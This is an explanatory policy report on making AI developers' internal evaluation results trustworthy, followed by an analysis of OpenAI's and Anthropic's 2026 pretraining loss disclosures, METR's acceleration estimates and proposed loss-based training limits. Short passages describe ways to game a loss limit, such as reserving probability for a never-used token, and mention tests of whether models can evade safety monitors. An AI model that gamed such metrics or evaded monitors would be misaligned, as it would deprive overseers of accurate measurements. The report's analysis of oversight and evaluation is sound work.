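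| How long it keeps the records | At least 10 years | 5 years for anything it redacted |

SB 53 also makes developers describe each redaction and justify it as far as they safely can, so readers at least know that something is missing. Large developers must also send California's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. But a summary can satisfy the law without giving the number of test questions, the settings or the individual answers.

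New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025. The RAISE Act would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was in use and for five more years. The state later amended the act to follow California's law in most respects. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also lets developers redact trade secrets and details that could endanger the public.

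None of these laws covers the fictional team's comparison, so if the company wants others to rely on the result, it will have to do the extra work voluntarily.

### Stating the claim and naming the model

Suppose a legislator is considering a rule on training data, and the company wants to cite its finding that mix B beat mix A by 148 correct answers to 140. The rough cost estimates that follow assume $2 per chip-hour, small training runs of 288 chip-hours like those for SmolLM3, and $30 for each new test question.

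The team should first write down exactly what it claims. The evidence could eventually support a sentence such as "Small models that we train on mix B answer more questions of this kind correctly than those we train on mix A." Writing the claim down takes about an hour and stops readers from applying the result to the company's finished product or to other kinds of questions. OpenAI set a similar limit in its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6. It published error rates from an internal test that it had built from conversations its models handled badly, and it warned that the rates did not represent average traffic. A precise claim may still be useless to the legislator. A company that wants to make a claim about its product has to test that product instead of relying on careful wording.

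The team must also identify the two models by checkpoint, which it didn't do in its message. It can use software to calculate a *hash* of each checkpoint and of the test program. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, so an outsider who later receives the files can confirm that they are the right ones. The team should add the date and every setting that affects the answers, including any filters. SecureBio, for example, reported that it tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 before the model's release, between 2 and 9 April 2026, with the biological content filter switched off.

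If another model grades the answers, the team has to identify that model too, and preferably keep a copy. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights group, tested whether language models steer home buyers by race. According to its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), one significant difficulty was that a company might retire the grading model, which would break the whole test. Recording all this takes minutes if software does it automatically, but the record doesn't prove that customers will get the model that was tested.

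### Fixing the protocol and writing new questions

The fictional team didn't have to decide in advance how to count the answers, so it could try several methods and report the most flattering result. If five independent scoring methods each have a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly showing a significant lead for B, the chance that at least one does so is 12 percent.

The remedy is *preregistration*, which means writing down the questions, scoring rule, number of training runs and planned analysis before seeing any results. The plan should also define a faulty run and say how large a lead would count as success. The team should send a dated copy to someone outside it. For a comparison this simple, preregistration would take one or two days of work. It can't improve a bad plan, and it fails if the team secretly runs the experiment first.

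The team has already used the 200 questions to help pick the winner, so it needs a held-out test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score. For a set of 200, that leaves about 50. A lead measured on 50 questions would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, three times the size of the lead. The network says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

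New questions are a better solution, and 1,500 of them would cost $45,000. People who didn't choose the data mixes should write them, and the engineers should not see them before the final run. An outside body could hold them. NIST plans to extend its own programme of hidden tests to hundreds of tasks, but it started with three. PYMNTS reports that the first tests are for models that handle images as well as text, so they would not be useful to this team yet.

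A held-out test removes the advantage B gained from questions that happened to favor it, but not any advantage from training on exam-like text. The team could check for the second advantage by rewriting some of the questions in another format.

### Repeating the training runs

The team trained only one model on each mix, so its result may partly reflect the *seed*, the number that sets a training run's random choices. To claim that the mix caused the difference, the team has to train several models on each mix with different seeds.

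Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest figure that Magnusson and colleagues found. If the new test has n questions and the team trains k models on each mix, the standard error of the lead in percentage points is roughly

√(1,994 / n + 8 / k)

The first term, calculated from the team's original answers, comes from the choice of questions, and the second comes from the training runs. The formula slightly overstates the uncertainty, because averaging several models also evens out some of their odd answers.

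| New questions | Training runs per mix | 95 percent margin on the lead | Cost of questions and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | ±8.3 points | $7,000 |
| 200 | 12 | ±6.4 points | $20,000 |
| 1,500 | 1 | ±6.0 points | $46,000 |
| 1,500 | 12 | ±2.8 points | $59,000 |

Establishing a 4-point lead would take both more questions and more runs. With both, the team has about an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the true lead is 4 points. If the true lead is only 2 points, the chance falls to about 30 percent, and the company may spend $59,000 on an inconclusive result, which it should also publish.

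Repeated runs can't show whether B would also be better for a large model, so a cautious report would state the size of the models tested next to the result.

### Settings, failed runs and raw records

Engineers who expect mix B to win may adjust the prompt until its model does well and then use the same prompt for mix A's model. The report should therefore describe how much effort went into getting the best performance from each model, including the prompts tried, the tools allowed and the number of attempts. It should also account for every training run. It is reasonable to exclude a run that stopped because a chip failed, but engineers can easily find a technical excuse to exclude a disappointing one. If a team trains three models on mix B and drops the worst, the average of the other two will be about 0.85 points too high.

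If software logs each run, collecting this information takes perhaps half a day. The information shows whether the team treated models A and B alike, but it can't prove that either model performed as well as it could. If a company has to keep parts of its elicitation methods private, Reed and colleagues suggest publishing as much as possible and having an outsider check the rest.

The team should keep every question, answer and grade, along with the test program, so that an outsider can do the paired calculation that wasn't possible from the chat message. People also have to read some of these records. NFHA checked by hand and found that some models had invented facts and some prompts had been faulty, which its automatic scoring had missed. Princeton University researchers found from transcripts of a customer-service test that the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which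 the final scores didn't show.

At two bytes per parameter, 24 models with a billion parameters each take up 48 gigabytes in total, which costs about a dollar a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. The text of the answers needs far less space. Organising the files so that a stranger can use them costs more, because it takes people's time. Reviewers can use good records to find scoring mistakes, but they can't recover a conversation that nobody logged.

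### Disclosing who chose what, and using a trusted reader

The report should also give the roles, though not necessarily the names, of the people who wrote the questions, selected the data mixes, excluded runs and decided to publish. It should state how many other data mixes the team compared and whether anyone's bonus depended on the result. Disclosing this takes about an hour and helps readers judge how much to discount the result, although it doesn't remove anybody's bias. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer for the same reason.

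The remaining problem is that the contents of mixes A and B are secret. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers, and the developers themselves. The company could publish a general description of the mixes and give the full lists, the logs and the held-out questions to a trusted body. That body would check them against the public report and publish a signed statement of what it had confirmed.

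Evaluators can also withhold test details from developers. SecureBio gives developers only summary statistics, so that they can't train for particular tasks, and forbids them to train on any part of its tests. It also publishes its own report where disclosure is appropriate, and corrects it when it finds errors. A trusted reader who held the fictional team's new questions could set the same conditions.

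A specialist might need two weeks to read the restricted material, and lawyers could easily take longer to agree on the terms. This review deals with the objection that nobody outside the company has seen the data, but it can't help if the company deposits the wrong files or the specialist depends on the company for work.

Making the internal result citable would cost around $60,000 for questions and computing, and would take several weeks of staff time, compared with an afternoon for the original decision. This would support one sentence about small models. A project like SmolLM3 includes about a hundred ablations. Even if all of them could share one set of questions, 24 runs for each would take 2.5 times as much computation as the main training run. A company should do this only for the few results it expects outsiders to use.

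### What a company can repair and what it must rerun

Some old results need less work, because the missing information still exists.

| Defect | Can the company repair it afterwards? |
|---|---|
| Claim too broad | Yes, by narrowing it |
| No error bars | Yes, if it kept the individual answers |
| Scores on different subsets of tasks | Yes, if it kept a result for each task |
| No human scores for comparison | Often, by testing people later or using published figures |
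| Unclear model version | Only if it kept the checkpoint and a dated log |
| Test questions that helped to pick the winner | No, it needs new questions |
| Analysis chosen after seeing the results | No, it needs a new test with a plan fixed in advance |
| One training run per mix | No, it needs more runs |
| Different tools or reasoning settings | No, it must test the models again |
| Lost answers, or a grading model that no longer exists | No, it must run or grade the test again |

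The SWE-bench Verified scores have both kinds of defect. If Anthropic kept its result for each task, it could recalculate its score for the 477 tasks that OpenAI used, but it would have to rerun the test to find out how Opus 4.5 would have done with reasoning switched on. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts to Google DeepMind's chart without rerunning any tests. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the human scores for one test came from a harder version.

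After a rerun, the company can cite only what the new experiment finds. The team's original 148 correct answers remain a reason to suspect that B is better. If the team has deleted mix A, or nobody knows exactly what it contained, the team can't do a valid rerun.

### How drug and chemical companies' own tests became acceptable

Regulators in other fields rely heavily on tests that companies run or pay for. Before approving a drug or pesticide, a government usually reviews animal studies done by the manufacturer or its contractor. In the 1970s, US inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest testing laboratories, had fabricated some data and could not produce the records for other data.

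The US Food and Drug Administration responded in 1978 with rules for *good laboratory practice*, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted international principles in 1981. A laboratory must write a plan before a study begins and name one director responsible for the study. Staff record the raw data promptly, and sign and date any changes. A quality assurance unit independent of the study checks the work. The laboratory then archives the plan, data, samples and final report. Government inspectors can visit and compare the report with the records. OECD countries generally accept each other's studies if they follow these principles and use agreed test methods.

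Companies still produce their own evidence under this system, but an inspector can reconstruct what they did. Converting the 200-question result uses many of the same tools, such as a plan fixed in advance, a complete archive and an outside reader. No comparable inspectors have a general right to examine AI developers' test records. AI developers also lack agreed tests like those the OECD publishes for chemicals, and a standard that takes years to negotiate might be out of date before anyone used it.

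The US rules exclude basic exploratory studies. They don't apply when a chemist screens hundreds of compounds to find a promising one, but they do apply to the later safety study of the chosen compound. AI developers could make a similar distinction, applying strict rules only to the few results that support a public claim, so that engineers could still choose a data mix quickly.

Good laboratory practice has critics, partly because regulators have sometimes treated compliance as a sign of good science. In the dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, academic researchers objected that agencies gave more weight to industry studies that followed the rules than to many university studies that didn't. They argued that one large industry study had used a strain of rat that barely responds to low doses of oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A imitates.

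## OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining loss figures as a test case

Regulators accept a chemical company's own safety study partly because an inspector can reconstruct it. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published one of their most closely guarded internal measures, the pretraining loss of their models, without inspectors or an agreed method. OpenAI hoped developers would use the measure to decide together when to stop. Both companies had collected the figures to guide their own research, so the release is a good test of how much outsiders can do with such evidence.

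### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the first figures on 22 November in an essay. *Perplexity and Intelligence* treats a language model as a compressor. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, because it only has to record where its predictions went wrong. Pachocki thinks most AI techniques draw on the intelligence that this process creates, so tracking it is key to understanding how AI advances.

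OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For GPT-3.5 and every later model, it has used internal company code that it keeps out of training. This makes leaked answers much less likely than on a public benchmark. But researchers who watch a number for years probably make choices that improve it, so the code may not be a strictly held-out test.

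Suppose a model predicts four tokens of code, giving the correct ones probabilities of 50, 25, 80 and 20 percent. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 1.61, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.98. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains OpenAI's chart the same way. Perplexity is e raised to that average, here about 2.7, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

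The table combines values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with two from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
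| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Future models that Pachocki expects to have new transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

A fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the exact text of a 100-token passage about 10 billion times more probable, because the small improvements per token compound.

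Pretraining loss also did not improve steadily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from post-training, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

Pachocki acknowledges that disclosing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it. Loss figures are easier to share than ablation results because they reveal OpenAI's progress without revealing its training methods.

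### METR's reading of the bend

Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which plots OpenAI's figures against the models' release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

This difference would matter to a policymaker mainly because it affects how much time there is to act. A company at 0.76 would reach 0.70, the edge of Pachocki's window, in less than five months at the faster rate. At the slower rate, it would take two years and nine months, which is enough time to pass a law.

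There is little evidence for the new rate, though. OpenAI published 13 models, and METR left one unreleased model out of the fit. Fitting the two lines requires four estimates: a starting level, two slopes and a date for the bend. All the models after the bend came out within about ten months, so the data can't show whether the faster rate will last.

Release dates create another difficulty, because a company can build several products on one base model. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, so they may well share a base model. If OpenAI kept improving its methods in 2024 and 2025 but rarely trained a new base model, the gains would have appeared all at once in 2026.

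Loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 over about four years, an average of about 0.058 a year. If OpenAI's methods had improved steadily at that rate, GPT-4.5 should have reached about 0.86 when it came out in February 2025, and it reached 0.876. GPT-4 fits less well, because it should have been at about 0.97 in March 2023 but was already at 0.91. On this account, the steep fall is partly catching up, and a company at 0.76 would need about a year to reach 0.70.

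METR's analysis also considers what further data would help, starting with the dates on which OpenAI trained each model. These would show whether OpenAI had made the improvements some time before releasing them. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation. If loss fell because OpenAI used far more computation, a limit on chips might slow the trend, but it would do less if better methods were responsible.

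### Whether measurement could explain the bend

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Every model predicts the same code, so an unusually easy file lowers all the losses, and its effect mostly cancels out when the models are compared. The remaining error comes from variation between files in how much better one model is than another. If that gap had a standard deviation of 0.1 across 50 files, the margin of error on the average gap would be about 0.028 either way. That is more than a year of progress before 2026, but much less than the 0.156 a year that followed. A small test set could therefore make the earlier progress hard to measure, but it is unlikely to account for the faster progress that came later.

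The *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, could also have distorted the curve. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, the average uncertainty per token rises. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to 0.859 on GPT-4's scale, making the improvement between them about 0.05 rather than less than 0.01. Correcting for this would make the early decline steeper and the bend less sharp, but would be very unlikely to remove the bend unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again in 2026.

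The philosopher Toby Ord worries more generally that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. He argues, for example, that recent models train with more emphasis on code, which would lower their loss on code without making them better at everything else. Patel and Han (2026) avoided this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by comparing their small models on benchmarks.

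Some evidence from open models, which anyone can download, counts against this criticism. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured these models' losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the three correlated strongly. But this doesn't establish what OpenAI changed in 2026. OpenAI could answer Ord directly by also publishing its models' losses on a few other kinds of text.

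Even if loss were measured perfectly, we wouldn't know how much a given fall matters. Some text is impossible to predict, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.50, a fall from 0.91 to 0.83 would remove 20 percent of the avoidable loss, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove 31 percent. Nor does loss falling seven times as fast mean that models become useful, or dangerous, seven times as fast.

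### A limit that companies measure themselves

Pachocki's essay proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The essay doesn't set the first limit. On 7 December, The Rupture Brief quoted Pachocki as telling MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point."

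*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki had already named: comparing companies, linking loss to tests that people can act on, accounting for progress after pretraining, and the unknown floor on loss.

Companies' per-token loss figures are hard to compare when their tokenizers differ. Suppose two companies' models predict a short program equally well, with a total loss of 180. One company splits the program into 200 tokens and reports 0.90, while the other splits it into 240 and reports 0.75. If companies had to stop training once loss fell below 0.80, only the second would have to stop. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would bind Anthropic first. OpenAI employees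 replied that they had made no specific proposal and that the adjustment is easy. In this example, dividing total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both companies the same figure.

Cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that can never write the letter Z. Its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but the model could still be extremely capable. A company could cheat more subtly by reserving 10 percent of the probability at every step for a token that never occurs. This adds −log(0.9), or 0.105, to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then score 0.865, not far from GPT-4.5's loss, and the company could remove the handicap after the test.

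An auditor who could read the training code would probably catch that trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about borderline cases, such as a company that changes its tokenizer or trains its model to predict several tokens at once. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman calls loss easy to manipulate and prefers limits on computing power. Davidmanheim thinks other plausible measures would be easier to game.

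Limits on loss would also let unused progress build up. Researchers could keep finding better training methods while the limit held and apply them all when it ended, or a thief could steal the methods and use them sooner. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do some good if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI. Pachocki does not name such a party. According to The Rupture Brief, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman did not name one either in their essay of 30 November, which revealed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September.

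### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes OpenAI's disclosure and calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan is much less keen on using it as a limit.

Each company tests on its own code and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. A lower loss for Anthropic could simply mean that its code is easier to predict. According to Faisal, Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models, and its lowest point is a system that the company uses internally and has not released.

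oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises Kaplan's three drawbacks. Loss misses the gains from *reinforcement learning*, the later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring answers. Companies can move the number by changing the way they train or the format of the evaluation. And a limit might push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be a more dangerous route.

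The evidence for the first drawback combines internal data from both companies. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark results into one score. Kaplan compared those scores with OpenAI's pretraining losses.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
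| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. Ivanov cites a trend of 16.6 points a year for the best models on Epoch's original index. If Anthropic's scale is similar, 22 points is about 16 months of progress that would not have shown up in OpenAI's loss figures. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

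These figures are good evidence that a limit on loss alone would be incomplete, even though both columns come from companies with a stake in the argument. The index would have to be badly wrong to erase a 22-point gap, and a company that wanted to discredit OpenAI's measure couldn't have chosen the losses, because OpenAI published them. However, the examples come from a period when reinforcement learning was improving quickly. They don't show that loss stopped mattering, and Kaplan thinks a low loss usually guarantees a certain level of ability.

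The published numbers provide much less support for the third drawback. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that a limit would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, but neither curve shows how dangerous that would be. The danger remains a forecast by a researcher who knows the field well.

Kaplan would prefer to use a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Evaluators embedded in the companies would check them. Both sides would base the rules on numbers their own company already calculates, so governments have a reason to ask for someone independent to choose the measures.

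According to Faisal, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed the same day that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. This may matter more to legislators than the curve, because California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. If McCandlish's figure covers every stage of training, the definition may miss most of those models. Legislators can immediately compare a precise computation figure with a legal threshold, but they can't do this with loss because no law yet contains a threshold for it.

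### How much models improve at a fixed loss

Kaplan's table shows that ability can rise while loss stays the same, but it covers only a few models. Ivanov tried to estimate how fast this happens. Outsiders could do this work because many developers of open models publish both the base model and the finished one.

Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters, and fitted a simple equation:

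capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date

Loss is measured independently of the tokenizer, and the score is the Epoch index. The coefficient c is the yearly gain in score among models whose base models have the same loss. It is estimated at 6.9 points, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of that gain remains when loss is held constant, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent.

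If the result applied to the leading companies, a limit on loss could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov thinks a slowdown that large is far from certain, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

OpenAI's figures are another reason for caution. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so the 22-point gain took about 11 months, a rate of 24 points a year at constant loss. That is more than three times Ivanov's estimate, though the OpenAI gain is measured on Anthropic's version of the index. Reasoning models arrived during those months, and Ivanov's sample contains only models that already had the new technique. A limit could look effective in data from a period with no new method of that kind, then fail when someone invented one.

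Still, an outsider can rerun this analysis, which nobody can do with either company's curve. Ivanov published the code and offers to supply the copyrighted test text on request.

### METR's report on Anthropic's capability index

On 5 November, a month before Kaplan's reply, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate relied on the index that Kaplan later used and on evidence that readers never saw.

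Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main calculation. METR fitted one trend to Anthropic's scores from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to the scores since then:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

The result was 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers chance errors under one method, and varying the method gives a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

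METR did the work without payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It could tell readers whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected, and both METR and Anthropic staff were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

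Readers can therefore repeat what METR concluded and how confident it was, but they can't check why it rejected some explanations. Lorica notes, for example, that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A legislator who cites the finding about bottlenecks is relying on METR's reputation.

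METR probably saw figures much like the ones Anthropic published in December. It had listed pretraining measurements among the data it saw, and in late November the policy advocate Nathan Calvin guessed, without inside knowledge, that the unredacted report contained Anthropic's loss scores. If he was right, Anthropic released within a month figures it had withheld to avoid helping rivals. OpenAI's disclosure may have influenced that decision, since a company loses less by revealing its position after a rival has done so.

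### Disputes over the trend line

The first dispute is about which models to count. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic's estimate in a recent system card was about 1.7. Adding internal models raised it to about 1.9 and, in Mowshowitz's view, ruled out the single-jump explanation. But outsiders can't test those internal models, so the most decisive data points are the hardest to check.

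Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A regulator concerned with Anthropic would want the 1.9 figure if the earlier scores are sound, while someone planning for the whole industry might prefer 1.4.

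The index also has a scale problem. The distance between two scores depends on the index's statistical model, much as the meaning of 15 IQ points depends on how the test's designers set the scale. If a point near the top represents less progress than a point near the bottom, part of the acceleration is an effect of the scale. OpenAI's loss also fell faster in 2026, which is useful support for the acceleration because the loss doesn't depend on benchmarks. However, it comes from a different company and a different stage of training, and both measures mostly concern tasks with clear answers.

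News coverage left out some of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by reporting that Anthropic develops its systems around twice as quickly as it did a year ago. METR's estimate covered only improvement on well-specified tasks and used a 19-month period as its baseline.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold, so small differences in wording matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that it had exceeded 2. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator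 implied 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

The public statement may have been accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it was misleading, because readers couldn't see how close the company was to its own limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR was able to correct the impression within three months because it had access that readers of the public report lacked.

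Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the redacted evidence without giving it to competitors, if they kept it confidential. They would still need help interpreting it, given how uncertain METR and Anthropic were.

### What a policymaker could cite

The disclosures support some statements well enough for a public document and leave others with almost no support.

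| Statement | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's newest base models predict its own code much better than its 2025 models did | Well, if one trusts OpenAI's measurements |
| OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 | Fairly well as a description, poorly as a forecast |
| Anthropic has better base models than OpenAI, or worse ones | Not at all |
| A limit on loss alone would miss large gains in ability | Well |
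| A limit on loss would halve the speed of AI progress | Weakly, from open models only |
| Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before | Moderately, for well-specified tasks, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 |
| AI research faces no bottleneck that will soon slow it | Only on METR's word |

The problem in the third row would be the easiest to fix. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared set of texts for testing every company's models. It could collect new code and prose written after the models' training data ends, as Ivanov did, and measure loss per character so that differences between tokenizers don't affect the comparison. If the gap between two models again varied by 0.1 from file to file, testing on 1,000 files would measure the average gap to within about 0.006. Each model would only have to process the text once, which takes very little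 computing.

The companies would have to let the tester run their base models, which they rarely share. The tester would need a way to confirm that each company had submitted its strongest base model, and would have to replace the texts regularly to keep them out of training data. The test would then produce a pretraining figure that could be compared across companies. Governments would still need a separate test of finished models, because GPT-4o and o3 would score almost the same on this one.
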